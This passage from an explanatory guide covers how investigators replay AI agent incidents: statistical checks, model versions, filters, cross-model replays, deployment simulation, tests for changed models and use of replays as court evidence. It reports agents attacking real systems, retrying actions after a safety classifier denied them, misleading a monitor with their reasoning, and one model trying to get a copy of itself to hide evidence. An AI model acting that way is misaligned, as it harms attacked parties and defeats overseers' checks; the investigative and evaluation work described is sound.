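| All 200 steps | 160 | 137 | 139 |

At a temperature of 0.5, the standard deviation is √(4.75 + 11.25 + 10), or about 5.1. The record falls 23 matches short of the prediction, or about 4.5 standard deviations, which is far too many to explain by chance. At a temperature of 1, it falls only two short, well within the standard deviation of about 6.3. A shortfall as large as the one at 0.5 suggests that the replays are too uniform or that their context is wrong. Too many matches in the record would probably mean that the replays are too random.

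The shop should also count how often the agent takes an action that matters to the investigation, such as passing a case to a person. If the replays predict 12 of these handoffs in the 200 steps but the record contains 30, the original agent may have received a reminder that is missing from the log. The shop could easily overlook this difference if it counted only the total number of matches.

With 200 steps, the check will often miss an overall error smaller than about eight percentage points. It can also pass when the replays are wrong only at the fork point, for instance because one tool result from the incident is incomplete. A failed check is more informative, because investigators then know to fix the replay before interpreting any rate from it.

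## When the model has changed or only its developer can run it

A replay also needs the model that acted. Suppose that in June, the refund shop investigates a refusal from February. The product still has the same name, but the provider retrained the model in April. Even if the shop restored the context perfectly, it would be testing a model that had no part in the refusal.

### What one product name can hide

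| What can change | Possible effect on the refund agent | Does a dated identifier fix it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | New training makes it more or less willing to refuse | Yes |
| System prompt | A new line tells it to be generous to loyal customers | No |
| Safety filters | A filter blocks one of its steps, and it tries another | No |
| Reasoning setting | It reasons more briefly and overlooks an exception | No |
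| Tools | It can now pass the case to a person | No |
| Serving precision | A compressed version decides close cases differently | Usually not |

A dated identifier, which is a model name with a date or version number attached, normally refers to one fixed set of weights. An undated name usually refers to whichever version the provider currently recommends. Agent software often requests the undated name, so the log should record the identifier that the provider returns with each reply.

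OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 in August 2026 without changing its name, so a log entry that lists only "GPT-5.6" could refer to the model before or after the update. OpenAI also explains that it tests safety at its lowest reasoning settings, because most use happens there, and capability at its highest. A published safety rate may therefore be a poor estimate for an agent that runs the same model at high effort.

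Weights also change before release. Developers save copies during training, called checkpoints, and two checkpoints of one model can behave very differently. Anthropic ran Opus 5 through 12 scenarios designed to provoke biased reasoning, five times each, at three stages of its reinforcement learning. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is worst, its average score fell from about 4.4 early on to 1.9 midway and 1.7 near the end. To replay the January 2026 incident, which involved an early version of Opus 4.6, investigators would need that version, not the released one.

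Filters make cyber cases especially hard to replay. Ordinary customers get models with filters that block hacking, while Anthropic gives evaluators and some early partners versions with fewer filters. When Anthropic ran the filters from Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 over its first three incidents, every one triggered within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions described a hacking exercise. A customer who tried to replay one of these incidents would trigger the filter and learn nothing about the agent's reasons.

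Other filters let the agent continue but change what it reads. In the automatic mode of Anthropic's coding tool, a classifier checks each proposed action, and the agent sees any refusal and the reason for it. Anthropic estimates that the classifier would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions, 55% of Opus 4.7's and 7% of the internal research model's. In a small number of replays that continued after a denial, Mythos 5 often tried a similar action another way, whereas Opus 4.7 generally gave up the attack. Replays with and without the classifier are therefore different experiments, even if the weights are identical.

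### Replaying one model's record with another

If the original model is gone, using its successor can be misleading. Anthropic showed this by restarting nine models from the same points in its three main incidents, each just before a harmful step. The table gives the share of single-turn replays in which a model did not proceed.

| Model replayed | Mythos 5 commits to its plan | Internal research model turns to its neighbours | Opus 4.7 finds the real company |
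|---|---|---|---|
| The model that acted | 23% | Near 0% | 17% |
| Opus 4.8 | 80% | About 25% | About 48% |
| Opus 5 | 100% | Near 0% | About 48% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 85% | 75% | 82% |

Sonnet 5 also declined every time at the first point, but only about a quarter of the time at the second.

Suppose Mythos 5 no longer existed and investigators used Opus 5 at the first point. They would find a baseline of zero and might call the attack a fluke, although Mythos 5 went ahead in 77% of its own replays. They also couldn't test the stated reason by removing it, because a rate of zero can't fall. At the second point, Opus 5 would give almost exactly the right baseline. The investigators couldn't know in advance from the transcripts which result to trust, and no single correction to Opus 5's rates would fix both.

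The same problem affects replays of the internal research model's decision to stop. That model stopped in 5.5% of replays, Mythos 5.1 in about 14%, and Mythos 5 in under 1%. The other six models never stopped, so replaying the context with any of those six would have made the recorded decision look impossible.

At each of the three points, the model that acted was the least likely to decline, though two others tied with it at the second. This is partly a selection effect, since these transcripts came to light because the models that wrote them misbehaved. A model may also be more likely to continue text it wrote itself. But a model can persist even when it didn't write the text, as Opus 5 did at the second point.

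Anthropic warns against using these results to estimate how often Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1 would misbehave on their own, because the replays fill the context with another model's actions and then sample only one turn. Fresh scenarios are better for this purpose, since Opus 5 might never have looked for its target's neighbours, or might have reached that point by a route that made the danger more obvious.

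Anthropic adds a similar caution about follow-up questions, because a model may judge another model's conduct differently from its own. When asked whether the reasoning in the transcripts was biased, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 answered yes nearly every time. Mythos 5 answered yes only about 23% of the time for its own transcript and about 37% of the time for the internal research model's. Favoring its own conduct might explain the first rate, but the second was also low. So the newer models' higher rates probably aren't just a result of judging another model's work.

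Replays with several models still help separate the effect of the situation from the effect of the model. At the point where Mythos 5 committed to its plan, most of the older models declined in 53% to 67% of replays and went ahead in the rest. The context evidently led models in general to go ahead some of the time, and Mythos 5 was unusually likely to do so.

### When the newer model is the right one

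A shop that is about to upgrade its agent should replay old cases with the new model to see how the new agent would treat its customers. The old model's rates serve only as a comparison.

OpenAI does this on a large scale and calls it deployment simulation. It takes sessions from an earlier model, has a new model continue them before release, and counts how often the new model misbehaves. Williams and colleagues used the 120,000 staff coding sessions from GPT-5.4 to simulate GPT-5.5 in the same job, according to The Daily Pac's *OpenAI’s Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026). OpenAI has since included forecasts for both ChatGPT and its own internal traffic in the GPT-5.6 system card, which describes the model's safety tests.

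AI Brief (2026) reports that across about 1.3 million conversations with the GPT-5 series, half the predictions were off by a factor of 1.5 or more. If the method predicts 10 cases of misbehaviour in 100,000 conversations, an error of 1.5 times means the real number is about 7 or 15. This figure comes from chat. The realism test on the coding sessions doesn't measure this accuracy, because a convincing session can still give the wrong rate of misbehaviour.

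Another advantage of real sessions is that models seldom mistake them for tests. According to The Daily Pac, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4% of real traffic and 5.1% of simulated traffic as looking like an evaluation, compared with nearly 100% of traditional coding tests.

The method can't reveal behaviour in situations that the old traffic doesn't contain. If an action never appears in 120,000 independent replays, its true rate in that kind of traffic is probably below 1 in 40,000, but it could be higher in other kinds. The Anthropic incidents needed an unusual combination of an exercise with no solution within its scope, mixed signs about whether it was real, and an open internet connection. Anthropic says it had never tested a model in a cyber exercise with the first two features. People may also give a new model harder tasks than they gave the old one, because they trust it with more.

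### Detecting a changed model from its outputs

A customer who suspects that a provider has changed a model can compare samples from before and after the suspected change. Suppose the refund shop saved 100 answers to the prompt "Pick a number from 1 to 10" in February and collects another 100 in June.

| Answer | February | June |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 60 | 42 |
| 3 | 25 | 33 |
| Any other number | 15 | 25 |

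If nothing has changed, the best estimate of the expected counts is the average of the two columns, which is 51, 29 and 20. The chi-square statistic adds up how far each observed count *O* is from its expected count *E*:

*χ*² = Σ (*O* − *E*)² / *E*

Here the statistic is about 6.8, and an unchanged model would give a value at least that high about 3% of the time. This suggests that the model has changed, but a team that tested 20 such prompts at the usual 5% level would expect about one false alarm even if it hadn't. The team can avoid this by adding the 20 values and testing the total, which for an unchanged model would average 40 and exceed 56 only about 5% of the time.

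Long answers almost never repeat exactly, so counting them doesn't work. The shop can instead choose a measure *k* of how similar two texts are, such as the share of positions at which they have the same character, and calculate the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = average *k*(old, old) + average *k*(new, new) − 2 × average *k*(old, new)

Each average covers pairs of different samples. The result is close to zero when an old text resembles a new one about as much as it resembles another old one. To see how large the result could be by chance, the shop shuffles the "old" and "new" labels at random and recalculates, perhaps 1,000 times. If only eight shuffles give a result as large as the real one, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

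In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin applied a test of this kind to companies that host Meta's open Llama models. Of 31 services, 11 gave outputs detectably different from those of Meta's released weights. The test had a median 77% chance of detecting an alteration, using an average of ten samples per prompt.

A positive result could come from a change in the weights, a hidden instruction or the numerical precision, and the test doesn't show which. With enough samples, it will also detect differences too small to affect any decision. A negative result on harmless prompts is weak evidence that the model is unchanged, since a provider might retrain a model to refuse cyberattacks without changing how it picks numbers. Some test prompts should therefore resemble the fork point.

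Replaying from the fork point is a very sensitive test of whether the model has changed, if someone has published the original model's rate there. Mythos 5 declined to proceed in 23% of replays from the point where it committed to its plan, so the chance of it declining five times in a row is 0.23⁵, or about 1 in 1,550. Five refusals in five replays would therefore be strong evidence that a service was running something other than the Mythos 5 that Anthropic tested, or had put a filter in front of it.

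All these tests need samples from the original model, so a customer should collect them as soon as it learns of an incident, even before deciding whether to investigate. If the model has already changed, the only samples left from the original are the ordinary steps in the customer's logs.

### Retired models and preserved weights

Providers eventually stop serving old models. In November 2025, Anthropic committed to keeping the weights of every model it has publicly released, and of any model it uses heavily in-house from then on. It will keep them for at least as long as the company exists. Its policy at the time was to give customers at least 60 days' notice before retiring a released model.

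Anthropic can replay an old incident because it keeps the weights, but its customers lose that ability on the model's retirement date. Customers can use the notice period to run baselines for any open case, but not for incidents that nobody has discovered yet. Anthropic took about seven months to find the one from January 2026.

The commitment doesn't clearly cover checkpoints that were never released, but the checkpoint in the January case survived. Anthropic asked the early version of Opus 4.6 follow-up questions. It answered 79% of the time that its targets had been built for the exercise, and 21% of the time that they were real systems whose owners were taking part. It never settled on the correct answer, which was that the owners had nothing to do with the exercise.

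A developer also has to preserve the software that formats the prompts and runs the model, because the weights are useless without it. The problem is much smaller for models with downloadable weights. Anyone who kept a copy of the weights can run the model, and two people can compare hashes of their files to check whether they have the same one.

### Who can run a full replay

The developer usually has everything needed for a replay, including old checkpoints, unsummarised reasoning and the ability to switch off filters. It can also search for related cases. After finding the January incident, Anthropic scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. It found no other case of similar severity.

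A customer has its own logs and can use the product, with its filters on, until the model is retired. The victim of an attack may have only its own server records. In the PyPI case, the security firm whose database Mythos 5 entered could have seen from its records which credentials the intruder used and what it read, but not that the intruder thought it was in a simulation.

Not having the reasoning can help. According to Anthropic, the monitor that Mythos 5's arguments misled flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it could see the reasoning and about 50% when it couldn't. In the internal research model's case, by contrast, the monitor noticed the harm only because the model had described it. An outsider who has only the actions can often judge whether an agent did something wrong, but can't test the reason it gave.

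Outside bodies can get some of the developer's access by agreement. Järviniemi and colleagues report that AISI had access to the full reasoning of every model it studied and ran them all with the cyber filters off. But they couldn't properly assess one of their explanations, that Mythos 5's alignment training had carried over better to direct questions than to long tasks, because they lacked detailed information about how Anthropic trained the model.

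METR's agreement with Anthropic runs for an initial eight weeks, and both sides can agree to extend it. Anthropic says it gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information with METR's investigators. The published terms don't specify whether METR can run the old models itself. If it can't, it has to rely on Anthropic to run any new replay experiments. Outside review had already proved useful before METR reported anything, because Anthropic found the transcripts containing the January incident while assembling material to share with METR.

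METR (2026) gives another reason for wanting this kind of access in its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had told METR about incidents inside the company, including a model's attempts to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR writes that it might become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since they could have learned to avoid detection. It thinks evaluators can't check this in a standard pre-release test, because they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

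Anthropic has also published the Mythos 5 transcript, so anyone can check the company's quotations from it, look for passages the company overlooked, and restart other models from the same points. Replaying Mythos 5 itself is harder. Anthropic says that some partners have access to it without the cyber safeguards, so they could in principle try. Nobody outside Anthropic can replay the internal research model without the company's help.

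### Replay as evidence in court

A lawsuit over an agent's action could depend on questions that replays address. For example, the security firm might claim that Mythos 5 attacked recklessly, and Anthropic might answer that the model made an honest mistake. In US federal courts, an expert witness would most naturally present the replay under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. The side that calls the expert has to show that the testimony more likely than not rests on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to these rules, says that Rule 702 also covers any AI the expert used to reach a conclusion. For replays, that would include the grader and any model that simulated the tools.

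The rules are less clear when no expert is involved. *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026) reproduces a summary by the law professor Jeffrey Bellin, who thinks the existing rules mostly work but leave a gap when ordinary witnesses repeat what an AI told them. For example, no rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the culprit. In the refund case, the manager who asked the agent the next morning why it had declined could try to repeat its answer in court, even though that answer may only be the model's guess from the transcript.

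Proposed Rule 707 would close this gap, but the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules decided on 7 May 2026 not to advance it. After public comments on the first version, the committee revised the text for further study. Under the revised draft, anyone offering AI output that amounts to expert opinion would have to meet the standards of Rule 702 and give the other side notice. They would also ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system produced the output.

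Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version of proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 was more than three years from taking effect. The advisory committee then scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether the rule is needed, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Law360's undated *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

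The notes to the revised draft are still a good guide to what a judge might ask about a replay under Rule 702. They suggest considering whether anyone has validated the process in similar circumstances, which records the system keeps or deletes, whether someone else can reproduce or audit the output, and whether independent evaluators and the opposing side have access to the system. A developer that replays its own unreleased model and publishes only percentages would have poor answers to most of these questions, even if its work was careful.

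The notes add that a court should usually find an AI system's result unreliable if nobody can explain how the system reached it, unless validation studies show a low error rate. This favours replays over an agent's own explanation, because investigators can measure a grader's error rate against replays that people have labelled, and can test the whole procedure on agents with planted causes. Nobody has a comparable error rate for the refund agent's explanation. A certificate that the transcript is authentic doesn't supply one, since it shows only that the agent wrote the reason.

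Replaying the same context can produce different text each time, so an expert should say in advance how close a second set of results must be to count as reproducing the first. If the refund agent's true refusal rate is 80%, two sets of 100 replays will differ by more than about 11 points only 5% of the time. If the first expert got 80 refusals, a second expert who got 72 would have confirmed that result, but one who got 55 would have found something wrong.

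### What to disclose

For another party to repeat a replay, the first should hand over:

- the identifier or checkpoint of the model, with its system prompt, filters, tools, reasoning setting and sampling settings
- the full context at each fork point, with every redaction marked
- all the fork points tried, including those that produced nothing interesting
- the exact wording and position of each edit, neutral edits included
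- the definition of the action, and the date on which the investigators settled it
- the text of every replay as well as the counts
- the model and instructions behind any simulated tool results, with the number of results it rewrote
- the grader's instructions and labels, with the sample that people checked by hand

Some of this material will contain credentials, personal data or information that would help someone carry out an attack. A court could issue a protective order limiting who sees the evidence, much as AISI and Anthropic restricted the unredacted transcripts to a few researchers.

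If only the developer can run the model, the other side can't repeat the tests even with full disclosure. This is especially a problem if the developer is the defendant. One solution is for the opposing expert to write the edits and record a prediction for each. The developer then runs them under the supervision of a neutral expert, who sends every output to both sides. They should run the unedited context first, to check that the developer is using the right model. In 100 new replays of Mythos 5 at the point where it committed to its plan, it should decline roughly 15 to 31 times.
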